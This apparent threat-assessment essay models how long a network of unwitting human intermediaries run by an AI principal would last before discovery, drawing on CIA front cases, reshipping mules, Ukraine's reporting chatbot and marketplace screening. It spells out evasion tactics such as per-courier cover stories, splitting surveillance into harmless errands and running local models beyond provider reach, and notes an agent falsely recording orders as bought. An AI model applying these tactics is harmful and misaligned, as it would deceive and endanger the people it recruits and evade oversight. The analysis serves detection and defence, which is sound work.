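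The company that provides the model is in a better position than any of them, because every persona's conversations may pass through its servers. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic described a commercial operation that had used its Claude models to run more than 100 political personas on social media. Anthropic banned the accounts behind it. In November 2025, it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attacks on about thirty organisations. It had noticed the activity in mid-September, and over the next ten days it traced the operation and banned accounts as it found them. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024.

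These are the companies' own accounts, and they cover only the operations that the companies found. They suggest that a provider can unravel an operation within days of noticing something, but they don't show how long noticing takes or how many operations the provider misses. People also ran these operations, and they chose a service whose owner could read what they did. An AI that ran a copied or publicly downloadable model on its own computers would have no provider to close its account. Banks, marketplaces and phone companies could still see the parts of its operation that involved them.

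### Which handicaps would fade

Many of the mistakes in Andon Labs' experiments came from poor memory. Mona ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a small café, and bought canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. Petersson said that when an old order falls outside the window, Mona "completely forgets" it (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Luna's lost attendance policy looks like a similar fault. Longer windows and better notes should reduce such errors.

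Handling many tasks at once was another weakness, which matters for an AI with a thousand intermediaries. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists sent requests to Vendo, another Andon Labs agent, which was supposed to buy supplies for attendees. Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they were not. It then ordered everything the night before the conference. Lukas Petersson said that it was very good at a single task but got overwhelmed by a hundred at a time. Using a separate copy for each intermediary might avoid the overload, but the copies would rely on shared notes, and a false note would mislead all of them.

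The agents have also been easy to fool. In Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), a customer persuades an agent to include made-up trust and business scores in every message, and the agent then prioritizes raising the scores over making money. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that people in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom quickly manipulated an agent that ran a vending machine there. A worker who wanted more money, or a police officer using the worker's phone, could try to manipulate an AI principal in the same way.

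In one sign of improvement, Vendo turned down a request backed by a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior Fortune staff. But The Next Web reports that Anthropic still found its own shopkeeping agent worryingly naive about contracts and imposters, even after a better model and better tools had largely ended its losses. Agents may therefore become competent at buying and selling some time before they become good judges of people.

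METR reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow between four and five times in the eight months after Luna's shop opened. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, so the figure is only a rough guide to how quickly an AI would get better at managing rotas and painters. But Luna itself has since changed models. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, from December 2026, shows a tablet in the shop that lists Luna's model as Claude Fable 5.2. Luna's mistakes last spring are therefore a poor guide to what it would do now, and a threat assessment that relied on them would soon be out of date.

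A better model would not remove the other handicaps. An AI would still have no legal identity, and so no right to a bank account, unless the law changed. It would also still have to rely on people's photographs unless it controlled machines on the spot. A more capable AI could still reduce the damage. It might choose more reliable workers, notice more inconsistencies in what they sent, or find better reasons for someone to lend it her name.

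Progress in AI may not make faked work any easier to detect, because workers will have better tools too. Someone paid 40 dollars to deliver a parcel can already use an image generator to fake a photo of it on a doorstep. As AI systems make fewer clumsy errors, intermediaries will have fewer chances to notice something odd in a client's messages. Banks, landlords and the people whose names are on the accounts will then matter more for discovering an AI principal, because it will still need them.

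## Read the record of how long unwitting people stayed unaware

The CIA secretly paid for much of the work of the US National Student Association for about 15 years before a magazine exposed it in 1967. Criminals who hire people to forward stolen goods usually drop them after about 30 days. Neither figure measures how long one person stayed unaware, because the association's officers and staff kept changing and the criminals decided when to drop people. The best-documented unwitting employee of the association had worked there for about a year when a colleague told him the truth.

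The case of Edwin Wilson, a former CIA officer, falls between these. Of the people who worked for him in Libya's service, one stayed for several weeks and another for about six months, both believing that the CIA had approved the work. To compare such cases, we need to know what each person did not know, how long they stayed unaware, what ended their unawareness, and whether the principal needed a state.

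### Fifteen years at the student association

The National Student Association brought together student governments from American universities. It held a yearly congress, ran exchange and travel programmes, and sent delegates to conferences abroad, where they competed with a Soviet-controlled student organisation. It never had enough money for this work. The CIA's payments to the association became regular in 1952, according to Time.

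*Hearts and Minds* (Warner, 1999), a secret CIA history that the agency released with many cuts in 2025, divided the people involved into witting leaders and the "unwitting memberships and colleagues" they dealt with. *NSA's 15-Year Lie Was Finally Too Much*, Kramer's article in Harvard's student newspaper, reported a 1967 account by the chairman of the association's supervisory board of how a student became witting. The chairman said that the CIA ran a security check on the student without his knowledge, and someone already in the secret asked him to sign an oath. Only then did the student learn that he now worked for the CIA and could go to prison for 20 years if he talked. Kramer added that some of the association's presidents from the 1950s remembered cooperating quite willingly.

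Everyone else could see what their work was, and it looked harmless because it mostly was. A student who arranged a real exchange visit did not know who paid for it, or that the payer had a say in the association's foreign programme. She lacked the third of the four facts and part of the second, and, as with the MKULTRA scientists, nothing in her daily work pointed to either. The agency also tried to leave its witting students free to behave like typical student leaders, according to *The Secret Alliance*, the CIA's chapter on the association.

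People stayed unaware partly because the association was real. It existed before the CIA began paying for it, held contested elections, and argued publicly about civil rights and Vietnam. Four American presidents sent greetings to its congresses. A new employee might have wondered whether a company she had never heard of was what it claimed to be, but she had no reason to wonder about the association.

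The money was harder to explain. In December 1950 someone offered to pay for Allard Lowenstein, the association's unwitting president, to attend a conference in Stockholm. Lowenstein later said he had found the offer suspicious and declined it when the person would not say where the money came from. CIA officers sometimes told recipients that money came from an anonymous donor, but the sums soon became too large to attribute to one person. The agency then set up its own foundations. By the mid-1960s CIA money was involved in nearly half of the grants for international work made by American foundations other than the three largest, according to the CIA's *Trial and Error* chapter on funding. A student officer who compared his association's funders with those of similar groups might therefore have found nothing unusual.

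Even so, the officer in charge of international affairs regularly had to explain why students had so much money for foreign travel, and why the foundations that provided it would pay for nothing at home. The conservative columnist William F. Buckley recognised that one of these foundations was a government front. Students for a Democratic Society, a left-wing group, read the association's annual reports and publicly concluded that the government must be paying. Some people who ran foundations in New York, whom the CIA's historian called "formally unwitting", had also guessed. So the 15 years measure only how long the secret stayed out of the press.

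### The lunch that ended it

Michael Wood joined the association in the spring of 1965 and became its chief fund-raiser. He grew frustrated because his colleagues were secretive about fund-raising and seemed to put little effort into it. In March 1966 the president, Philip Sherburne, who was witting and wanted to break with the CIA, explained over lunch that the CIA was funding the association. Kramer reported that Sherburne told Wood because he wanted him to find money to replace the CIA's. According to the CIA's historian, Sherburne told him because Wood had threatened to resign, Wood's staff were complaining about him, and Sherburne wanted peace in the office while he was away in Asia.

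Wood was astounded, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Spying on Students*. That summer he could not explain the missing money to the supervisory board without revealing the secret, so the board decided he was bad at his job. He lost the post in September and soon told his story to Ramparts, a Californian magazine. Its researchers traced payments through the foundations, and newspapers broke the news in mid-February 1967, as the National Archives recount.

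Wood spent about a year not knowing who was paying for his work. He noticed that something was odd but did not work out the cause, even though his job was to deal with money. Many of his predecessors probably left without learning more than he had. If a typical employee stayed for two years, seven or eight successive groups of employees could pass through in 15 years, and the CIA had to keep each group unaware for only two years. An arrangement that needed the same tenant or account holder for 15 years would be much harder to sustain.

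The CIA needed the backing of a state mainly for the witting people, because a private organisation could not have run the same security checks on them or threatened them with prison. The unwitting staff needed only a normal employer whose bills somebody paid. The secret still came out through a witting officer, despite his oath. Even if an AI principal had no witting helpers, people who read financial accounts could expose it. From late 1957, American tax rules required foundations to file lists of their grants that anyone could ask to see, so part of the CIA's money trail was open to the public for about nine years before Ramparts followed it.

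### Edwin Wilson's recruits

Wilson had spent 20 years working under cover for the CIA and a secret naval intelligence group. In 1976 he left government, and he and Frank Terpil, another former CIA man, agreed to help Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, train terrorists. They hired people with military or intelligence experience, some of whom believed they were working for their own country.

Kevin Mulcahy, a former CIA communications specialist, became a partner in the business in the spring of 1976, with a guaranteed income of $50,000 a year. A few days later he found orders for machine guns and silencers and telephoned the FBI. Hersh (1981) reported in *The Qaddafi Connection* that the authorities told Mulcahy the sale was legal and that they had nothing on file against his partners. Mulcahy concluded from this that the business must be a CIA operation. He became more certain when Wilson later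 took him to a senior CIA official's home.

Mulcahy changed his mind when his partners told him to arrange the purchase of a Redeye, an American anti-aircraft missile, for Gaddafi, according to Time's *Trafficking in Terror for Libya*. He searched the company's files, found plans for training Libyans in sabotage, and went to the CIA and the FBI that autumn, after about six months inside the business.

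Luke Thompson, a sergeant in the US Army's Green Berets, stayed unaware for a much shorter time. Philip Taubman of The New York Times told his story in an article preserved with the CIA's *Staff Meeting Minutes of 6 July 1982*. In July 1977 Pat Loomis, who introduced himself as a CIA agent, telephoned Thompson and asked him to recruit former Green Berets for a well-paid job abroad. The agency had dismissed Loomis for helping Wilson, though he was still on its payroll. Thompson says he reported the call to army intelligence officers, who checked and told him the job was "legal and aboveboard".

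He flew to Libya in August with three recruits. He saw a laboratory there where Americans were teaching Libyans to make bombs, and the direct link with terrorism troubled him. After several weeks of training Libyan commandos, he invented a personal reason to go home and reported what he had seen. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *CIA tied to Green Berets in anti-Qaddafi training*, the whole group consisted of one serving Green Beret and nine former ones. Many of them appeared before a grand jury in July 1979, and it indicted none of them.

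Both men saw signs of harm early on. Silencers and bombs disguised as household objects have few innocent uses. But a secret operation by their own government would have explained these things, and Thompson's former commanding officer told Taubman that the Libyan job was no stranger than many that the CIA had approved. Their belief in CIA backing hid who they were really working for and made the harm look acceptable. Wilson could create this belief without any actual CIA backing because he could rely on a real career, a real CIA employee and a real evening at an official's house. An AI could claim to speak for a government, as the callers who pose as the Security Service of Ukraine do, but it would have no such past for a recruit to check.

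Checking did not help either man. Mulcahy sensibly telephoned the FBI, but the answer left him more convinced than before. An official who finds nothing against a business may not have looked far, but the person who asked is likely to conclude that the business is genuine.

The recruits may have been much less mistaken than they later thought. Taubman's sources suggested that senior CIA officials close to Wilson may have approved the scheme in the hope of gathering intelligence, though the official whom Mulcahy met denied that the agency had authorized Wilson's work in Libya. When the government tried Wilson for exporting explosives to Libya, he said that he was still working for the CIA. Hughes (2003), in *United States v. Wilson*, threw out that conviction because prosecutors had used a false CIA affidavit about Wilson's dealings with the agency after he left it.

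The business continued after Mulcahy's discovery ended his part in it. He went to the authorities in the autumn of 1976, Loomis telephoned Thompson in July 1977, and prosecutors did not indict Wilson and Terpil until April 1980.

### Thirty days of parcels

A reshipping mule is a person who receives parcels at home and posts them on, usually abroad, without knowing that criminals bought the contents with stolen payment cards. Most apply for what looks like a part-time job with a shipping company. Hao, Borgolte and colleagues, in *Drops for Stuff* (2015), studied records from seven reshipping operations between 2010 and 2015, with help from the FBI and the US postal inspectors. The largest set of records covered 5,996 parcels in nine months.

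The work is ordinary, but the parcels contain clues. Each one arrives at the mule's home addressed to a stranger, the owner of the stolen card. The mule opens it, sometimes photographs the contents, and attaches a new label with a false sender's name. One label in the records listed a new $399 games console as used and worth $90. A mule who read the labels could tell something was wrong without knowing about the stolen cards.

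Operators typically used a mule for about 30 days from the first parcel, then stopped answering just before the first pay day. One operation promised 2,500 dollars a month. Hao and colleagues found no proof in the messages that any mule was ever paid. One mule asked about his first pay cheque on the second day and again on day 30, and kept posting parcels. On day 36 he asked, "When will my check be deposited!?" and got no answer.

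The 30 days measure how long the operators found a mule useful. Suppose an operation hires 100 mules, five become suspicious in the first month, and the operator drops the other 95 on day 30. The records would look the same whether those 95 would have become suspicious a week later or carried parcels for another year. Statisticians call such observations censored, because observation ended before the event happened. For example, we can say only that the mule who was still asking for his money on day 36 had probably not understood by then.

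The figure is also based on fewer people than the size of the study suggests. The chart of when mules started and stopped covers about 50 of them, all from one operation. In that operation's records, three quarters of the parcels had no mule's name attached, perhaps because the operator had already deleted the accounts. Mules who quit early may be missing for the same reason.

Some of the mules' suspicion came from other people. When operators supplied labels bought with stolen cards, post office clerks asked mules where the labels had come from, and some mules began to doubt their employer. Operators responded with fines of up to 1,000 dollars for criminals who used such labels. They evidently thought they could lose a mule over a clerk's question, even one who had noticed nothing strange about a parcel in someone else's name.

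A newer leak suggests the same practice. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) described a Russian-run service called SWAT USA Drop that listed more than 1,200 mules in the United States and stopped using them about 30 days after their first parcel. Brian Krebs, who runs the site, co-wrote the 2015 study, so the two accounts are not fully independent. He phoned Kareem, a mule in Maryland who had forwarded iPads and Apple Watches for several weeks and expected to be paid within days. Kareem learned from the call that he probably would not be. He had not left or complained before then, which again shows only that several weeks were not enough for him to find out.

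The trade continues, and Malwarebytes' *Beware of “Parcel Expert” job offers* (2026) describes recruiters who now use WhatsApp, mention well-known retailers, and offer up to 5,300 dollars a month. Malwarebytes gives no figures on how many people accept or how long they keep working.

Money mules, who pass stolen money through their own bank accounts, may be a closer match for the account holders that an AI would need. Hao and colleagues cite an Australian study of 660 confirmed money mules from 2007, but it looked at their age, sex and postcode, not at when they caught on. A money mule probably has less time than a reshipping mule, since the victim can report the missing payment and the bank can freeze the account, which would alert the mule even if he had noticed nothing himself.

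Reshipping operators could recruit people without a state's help. They still benefited from a state, because most of the parcels went to the Moscow area, where American police could not arrest the people who collected them.

| Person | What he did not know | How long it lasted | What ended it | Did the principal need a state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Wood, fund-raiser at the student association | That the CIA was paying | About a year | A witting colleague told him | Yes, for the money and to bind the witting officers |
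| Kevin Mulcahy, Wilson's partner | That the business was private, and what some of the goods were for | About six months | An order for a missile, then the company's files | Libya as a customer, and a false belief in American backing |
| Luke Thompson, Green Beret | That the mission was private, by his account | Several weeks in Libya | The link with terrorism | The same |
| A typical reshipping mule | That the goods were stolen, and who wanted them | Unknown, but operators used him for about 30 days | The operator dropped him and did not pay | No, though one sheltered the people who received the goods |

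### Why the known cases mislead

We know about most of these people because somebody exposed the arrangement. If another association took secret money for 30 years and nobody ever found out, it is not in the table. Leaving out such cases understates how long people stayed unaware.

Other omissions have the opposite effect. People who see through an offer at once never become intermediaries, so nobody counts them. One reader commented on Krebs's article that the "head of HR" of the same fake company as Kareem's had just phoned him, and that he had immediately sensed a scam. The operator's records would leave him out rather than list him as a mule who lasted zero days.

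Long arrangements are also easier to come across. Suppose ten begin every month, and nine end after one month while one lasts 20 months. On a given day, about nine short ones and 20 long ones will be running. If the police uncovered all of them that day, 69 percent would be long ones, although only 10 percent of the arrangements that begin each month are long. Something similar may explain why historians write books about the student association and not about the approaches that failed in a week, such as the offer to Lowenstein.

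The reshipping records are better in this respect because they come from the operators' files and include mules whom the police never found. Some of the operations were still running when Hao and colleagues published. But the operators kept those files to move parcels, so they had no reason to note when a mule first felt uneasy.

People's later accounts are also unreliable. Thompson avoided an indictment by testifying, and Taubman raised the possibility that Thompson had invented the army's approval to justify himself. Two intelligence officers at his base contradicted each other about what had happened, and his commanding officer said he had granted Thompson leave because his staff thought Thompson was looking into a civilian job. Anyone under arrest also has a reason to claim ignorance. People who are in no danger may instead exaggerate and say they knew all along, as some volunteers in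 the WhatsApp experiment may have done.

### People who suspect and do not ask

Some people are somewhere between aware and unaware. Mulcahy, in Hersh's words, "believed or wanted to believe" that the CIA was behind his partners. He had a good salary and the promise of a farmhouse he hoped to turn into a home for troubled teenagers. Krebs thinks most reshipping mules want easy money and so avoid asking too many questions. This is his impression from years of reporting on them, not a measurement.

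Lawyers call it wilful blindness when a person strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it. Courts often treat it as knowledge. The leading American case resembles the courier's. A man named Jewell met a stranger in Tijuana who offered him marijuana and then 100 dollars to drive a car across the border. Jewell noticed a hidden compartment in the car but did not look inside, and customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in it. He said he had not known it was there. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1976, reasoning that a person who avoids the truth to have a defence is as much to blame as one who knows it.

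The US Supreme Court set out a two-part test for wilful blindness in 2011, in a patent case about deep fryers. The person must believe there is a high probability that the fact is true, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Carelessness is not enough, so a courier who never wonders about her sealed boxes is not wilfully blind, even if a sharper person would have wondered. She might be if she noticed a clinic's name on some papers, thought they were probably stolen, and asked her client to use thicker tape. English courts also treat someone who deliberately shuts his eyes to the obvious as though he knew.

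Recorded durations of ignorance are hard to interpret because people may hide their suspicions. If a courier begins to suspect in her second month but keeps quiet until her arrest in the twelfth, the police may record a year of ignorance. Her lawyer would prefer that version, but a court might decide that her ignorance ended in the second month.

To a principal, a courier who suspects something but keeps delivering may be almost as useful as one who suspects nothing, at least until someone questions her. The time until a person stops work or talks may therefore be more useful to measure than the time until she realises something. For Mulcahy the two times were about the same, whereas Wood knew for about six months before he went to Ramparts. But suspicion can make an intermediary less reliable. She may ask for more money, keep copies of messages in case she needs them, or be quicker to help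 the police.

### What seems to make the difference

Unwitting people probably stay unaware for less time when they can see signs of harm. Mulcahy had a high income and believed he had the CIA's approval, but he still left after six months. Wood's colleagues also had an institution they trusted, but their work gave them no reason to fear that they were hurting anyone. The two women used in the killing of Kim Jong-nam were given odd pranks to perform from the beginning, and only about six weeks passed between their recruitment and arrest. Russia's recruits provide little evidence on this point because investigators know of only one job for most of them.

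Money prompted much of the suspicion. Lowenstein wanted to know where it came from, Wood could not understand why nobody tried harder to raise it, and the reshipping mules noticed when it did not arrive. Regular pay from a believable source therefore seems to help keep people unaware, and an AI without a legal identity would have trouble providing it.

These are guesses from a handful of American cases that differ in several ways at once. The student association combined ordinary work, steady funding and a respected name, so we cannot tell which mattered most, or whether it would have lasted with only two. The mules had ordinary work but no pay or well-known employer. Their case might have shown how long ordinary work alone keeps people unaware if the operators had not dropped them so early. None of the records follow a group of unwitting people from the day they started until each found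 out, so none give a discovery rate.

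## Estimate how soon a network would be discovered, and what would speed discovery

No one has measured how often such networks are discovered, so any estimate of how long an AI principal's network would last has to rest on assumptions. Under one set of assumptions, a network of 100 unwitting intermediaries would run for ten months on average before one of them reported it, and a network of 1,000 would run for one month. An AI might be able to run a very large network, but a larger network would be reported sooner. The harm to the network would depend on how many other people the first report led investigators to.

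### A simple model

Let N be the number of intermediaries working at any one time. Let h be the discovery rate, the chance that a given intermediary realises in a given month that the task does harm. A courier who learns only that software books her deliveries doesn't count, because she has little to report. Let r be the chance that an intermediary who realises the task does harm tells the police, a bank or a marketplace.

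Suppose, for illustration, that each month one courier in 100 realises what she is carrying (h = 0.01), and one in ten of those reports it (r = 0.1). A network of 100 couriers then produces 100 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1 reports a month, or one every ten months on average.

The network could be reported at any time in the first nine of those months. The chance that none of the 100 people reports it in a given month is 0.999^100, or about 0.905. The chance of three such months in a row is about 0.74, so the chance of at least one report within three months is about 26 percent. The general formula for the chance of a report by month t is 1 − exp(−N × h × r × t), where exp is the exponential function.

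| Intermediaries (N) | Discovery rate (h) | Chance of reporting (r) | Average wait for the first report | Chance of a report within three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 months | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 month | 95% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 2 months | 78% |

The model assumes that the AI replaces people who leave, that couriers notice things independently of each other, and that the rates stay constant.

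A discovery rate of 0.01 a month favors the principal, because the average courier would take more than eight years to realise anything was wrong. That rate might fit couriers who carry sealed boxes and are paid regularly. Kevin Mulcahy, who could see that his partners were selling weapons, took about six months. If a hundred people took six months on average, h would be about 0.17, and the first report would come after about 18 days. But people who see the harm that clearly may also have done something criminal themselves, and so be less willing to report it. If only one in 50 of them did, the first report would come after three months.

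For 100 intermediaries, a reasonable guess is therefore that the first report would come after a few weeks to a few months if the harm is easy to see, and after perhaps a year if it is well hidden. Nobody has the data to narrow this down, and the first report may not reveal that an AI is involved.

A larger network gets as much work done before the first report as a smaller one. With these numbers, 100 couriers work for ten months and 1,000 couriers work for one, which is 1,000 courier-months either way. An AI that needed many small errands done at once would lose little by hiring more people. Karnofsky's headquarters is different because the lease must be held for five years, however many people the AI hires. If h were 0.01, ten leaseholders would have a 45 percent chance of producing a report in that time. If h were 0.05, which seems more realistic for people who get letters from banks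 and landlords, the chance would be 95 percent.

### What one report exposes

Suppose a courier in a network of 100 people reports her client, and the police find only her and one other person. The network has lost 2 percent of its people. If the police instead find 50 people through a shared payment account, the network has lost half.

A network of 1,000 couriers is reported once a month on average. If it loses two couriers per report, it loses 0.2 percent of them each month, and the number of applicants on RentAHuman suggests that an AI could easily replace them. If it loses 50 per report, it loses 5 percent a month and has to find 600 new couriers a year, which is a nuisance the network may survive.

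The smaller network also loses 5 percent of its couriers a month on average if each report exposes 50 people, since its reports come a tenth as often. Growing from 100 couriers to 1,000 therefore doesn't raise the share the AI loses each month, as long as a report exposes the same number of people as before. But if each report exposes half of either network, the small one loses half its people every ten months and the large one loses half every month.

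So scale is dangerous to an AI mainly when its intermediaries become more linked to one another as the network grows. They probably would, because an AI that struggled to open new bank accounts would use each account for more couriers. A report that led to the AI's own computers could end a network of any size.

### How Grimes estimated the life of a secret

The best-known model of this kind comes from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), in which the physicist David Robert Grimes wanted to show that conspiracies as large as a faked moon landing would have come out by now. He assumed that each conspirator has a small, constant chance of leaking each year, and that a single leak is enough to expose everything. Because the conspirators know the secret from the start, the model does not include a rate at which participants discover it.

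Grimes estimated that chance from three secrets that came out. The first was mass internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency, which Edward Snowden exposed after about six years. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for 25 years. The third was misleading forensic work at the FBI, which came out after six years. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of leaking by the time it did.

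Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA employees, which gave a rate of about four leaks per million people per year. The rate for Tuskegee was almost the same, while the rate for the FBI laboratory, with 500 people, was 60 times higher. He used the lowest rate, to favour the conspirators, and found that with a 5 percent risk of exposure, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years and at most 125 could keep one for a century.

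Each courier in the example above has a 1.2 percent chance of making a report in a year, which is almost 3,000 times Grimes's lowest rate and about 50 times his highest. At his lowest rate, 100 people would keep their secret for an average of 2,400 years, and at his highest for about 40.

Part of this gap arises because Grimes counted all NSA employees, most of whom probably knew nothing of the surveillance programme, so the rate among those who did know must have been higher. Those people had also passed security checks and could go to prison for talking, whereas a courier owes her client nothing. But the courier numbers may also be too high. A courier who never looks in the box can't report what is in it, and many who do look may stop answering messages rather than report it.

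Grimes's formula also limits leaks to an average of one a year, because it turns the expected number of leaks into a probability. For a moon-landing hoax involving 411,000 people, NASA's peak workforce, the formula gives 3.7 years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure. Multiplying the number of people by their leak rate, as in the courier model, gives 1.8 years. Even with a billion conspirators, Grimes's formula would give three years. The two methods agree closely for small groups, so the limit matters little for 100 couriers.

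The paper also contained a mathematical error. Grimes drew a curve for a secret whose keepers gradually die, and the chance that it had already leaked rose to 38 percent after 29 years and then fell. That chance cannot fall, because a leaked secret cannot become secret again. Little Atoms reported that several statisticians thought the mathematics was wrong. In a *Correction* (2016) published five weeks after the paper, Grimes replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over time. His main results did not change because they assumed a constant number of conspirators.

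### What the critics add

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen, in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), objected more to Grimes's evidence than to his formula. He pointed out that Grimes could work only from secrets that had been exposed. The record of unwitting people has the same problem.

He also built on a point by another philosopher, M Dentith, that no conspirator had revealed any of the three secrets. The people who revealed them worked for the institutions but were not part of the conspiracies. Snowden found out about a programme that others ran. Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee study, was a worried official elsewhere in the health service. The FBI chemist Frederic Whitehurst had taken no part in the misconduct he reported.

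The courier model also leaves out reports from anyone other than couriers. A flatmate might ask about the boxes, or a bank might question the payments. If such outsiders made another 0.1 reports a month, the average wait for a report on a network of 100 couriers would fall from ten months to five. A spy service faces outsiders too, but an AI would depend more on private companies that can see what it does.

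Hagen's other objections imply a longer wait. A leak may change nothing if nobody believes it or follows it up, and Mulcahy's first call to the FBI led nowhere. Police may well ignore a courier who says that her client answers messages suspiciously fast. If they took only one report in ten seriously enough to look for a network behind it, 1,000 couriers would still produce a report every month, but the average wait for an investigation would be ten months.

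A conspiracy can also succeed even if it is later exposed, since it may need to stay secret only until its task is done. An AI with 1,000 couriers and three weeks of errands would have about an even chance of finishing before the first report. The police might then find every courier but be too late to prevent the harm.

### When one discovery leads to others

Grimes assumed that leaks are independent events, and his later *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* calls the process "memoryless", meaning that what happened last month has no effect on what happens next month. That assumption describes a network poorly after its first arrest.

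Suppose the police arrest one of 100 couriers and a newspaper reports that she thought she was delivering printer parts. Thirty of the others read the story and recognise their own job. If each has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one will. In an ordinary week, the chance of a report from anyone in the network would have been about 2 percent. The WhatsApp experiment also ended with a sudden change of mind.

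The headline "Police uncover AI crime ring" would mean little to a courier who thinks she works for a repair shop, but a report that described the boxes and the cover story might alarm her at once. An AI that told each courier a different cover story would be less exposed to this risk, but it would have more stories to keep consistent.

People also differ in how likely they are to realise what is going on. If ten attentive couriers out of the 100 each have a 10 percent chance per month of realising, and the other 90 have none, the average is still 0.01 and the first month looks the same as before. But within a year, about 70 percent of the attentive couriers will have found out. If the AI does not replace them, reports will then come less than a third as often. A network that survives its first year with the same people may therefore be harder to discover than the simple model implies. This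 does not apply if the network keeps hiring, because it will keep bringing in attentive people.

Some doubts also arise on a particular day. Reshipping mules had an obvious reason for suspicion when payday passed and they weren't paid. Little Atoms questioned the assumption that a conspirator's chance of leaking stays constant, since some secrets matter less as the years go by. For a courier, the risk of discovery may instead grow with time, because she handles more boxes and one may split open.

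### Ukraine's reporting line

The Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) runs a Telegram chatbot that makes it easier to report a suspicious offer. It is called "Burn the FSB-man", after the Russian security service. The launch notice, *SSU calls on Ukrainians to report attempts of recruitment*, asks for the platform the recruiter used, the target he suggested, and his phone number or nickname. These details could increase linkage as well as r, because several people may report the same number.

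Ukraine's "Bust FSB agent" chatbot, which takes reports of Russian recruitment attempts, started in late 2024, according to ZMINA's *Almost 50 children told police about attempted recruitment* (2025). By April 2025 it had received more than 5,000 reports. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* credited it with helping to detain more than 600 people in 18 months. However, the official quoted in the article gave the number of detentions without attributing them to the chatbot, which had existed for only about a third of that period.

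The total had passed 18,000 by February 2026, according to LB.ua's *The SBU chat-bot on recruitment attempts has already received over 18,000 reports* (2026). It had grown by about 1,300 reports a month since the earlier figure. Many people will therefore report an offer when they know where to report it, at least in a country at war whose government keeps warning them.

We can't calculate r from this, because nobody has published how many people the recruiters approached. If they approached 10,000 people a month, about 13 percent reported the approach, but if they approached 100,000, only about 1 percent did. Some reports may also be mistaken or repeat each other.

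More importantly, the chatbot asks about recruitment attempts. Most of its users had probably refused an offer or were still considering one, whereas r in the courier model applies to people who have been doing the work for months. The reports therefore suggest that recruiting can expose a network before it has done anything, which the model leaves out. Suppose an AI writes to 1,000 people to find 100 couriers, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting the message. The chance of at least one report before the first delivery is then 63 percent. Advertising openly carries a similar risk. The typical listing on RentAHuman had 695 views, although an innocent-looking job gives those viewers little to complain about.

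In the Ternopil region, officers visited a school or university to warn students about recruiters. A few days later, a student told a juvenile police officer that someone had tried to recruit her. LB.ua reports that the police prevented a crime and identified the handler. The warning had probably made her more likely to recognise the offer and to report it. If a campaign doubled h and r among 100 couriers, the average wait would fall from ten months to two and a half.

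Warnings do not reach everyone. Olena Semykina, an adviser to the head of Ukraine's security service, told LB.ua about a military pensioner who thought he was working for that service and still believed it when officers arrested him. For someone like him, h may be close to zero, and only another person's report or an investigation would reveal what he was doing.

The Security Service of Ukraine gives newer figures, on crimes, in *The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor*. It counted more than 300 acts of sabotage and terrorism in 2026, and said that it and the police had solved 249 of these and that they had prevented 84. It did not say how many of these successes began with a report from the public. That number would be much better evidence about reporting than the total number of messages.

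### Screening job listings

A marketplace can check for harmful jobs before anyone accepts them. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules for flagging listings on RentAHuman, based on signs such as requests to create accounts, payment outside the site, or very many places at a very low price. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings. According to the researchers, 51 of these were abusive and one was harmless.

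This result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers wrote the rules after classifying the listings and then tested them on the same listings. They also re-examined two borderline cases because of the rules, and then counted both as abusive. A fair test would use listings from a later month.

The counts do not match either, since the six classes of abuse add up to 35 cases but the test of the rules includes 51. If 35 is right, at least 17 of the 52 flags were false alarms. A moderator could still cope, because the site got only 10 to 15 new listings a day and the rules would flag about two of them.

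On a large marketplace, even a good rule produces many false alarms. At a rate of one harmless listing flagged in about 250, a site with 100,000 listings would have some 400 false alarms. If ten of the site's listings came from an AI principal, a moderator would have to pick them out from those 400. The rules might also miss all ten. Mehta and Deshkumar concede that a poster could reword a listing to get past the rules. An advertisement for someone to carry a sealed box across town on Fridays may contain nothing suspicious even without rewording.

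JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer who signed up for the site, describes a case that would be harder to discover. An AI agent tries to learn someone's daily routine by dividing the work into errands for different people, each of whom observes one ordinary fact. Each errand is harmless by itself, so each listing looks harmless too. The workers might never notice anything, so h would be close to zero. A marketplace could notice only if it compared listings from the same account and saw that they were all about one person.

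### Labels and the duty to disclose AI

Each RentAHuman listing had a label for the kind of poster behind it, but workers could not tell from the label whether they were applying to a person or a program. The label was "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, and Mehta and Deshkumar report that these included all 99 that came through channels meant for programs. (They also describe an automated account labeled "other", which does not fit that count.)

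The site could have done better by displaying whether each listing came from the website or a programming channel. This would not have relied on anyone's honesty, because the site's servers gave each account a code that showed the source. It would still miss a program that operated the website through a browser as a person does.

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires companies to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies this duty from 2 August 2026. The duty binds companies, and a misaligned AI that wanted to pass for human would ignore it. A company could still build this disclosure into the software around its model, where the AI might find it harder to remove.

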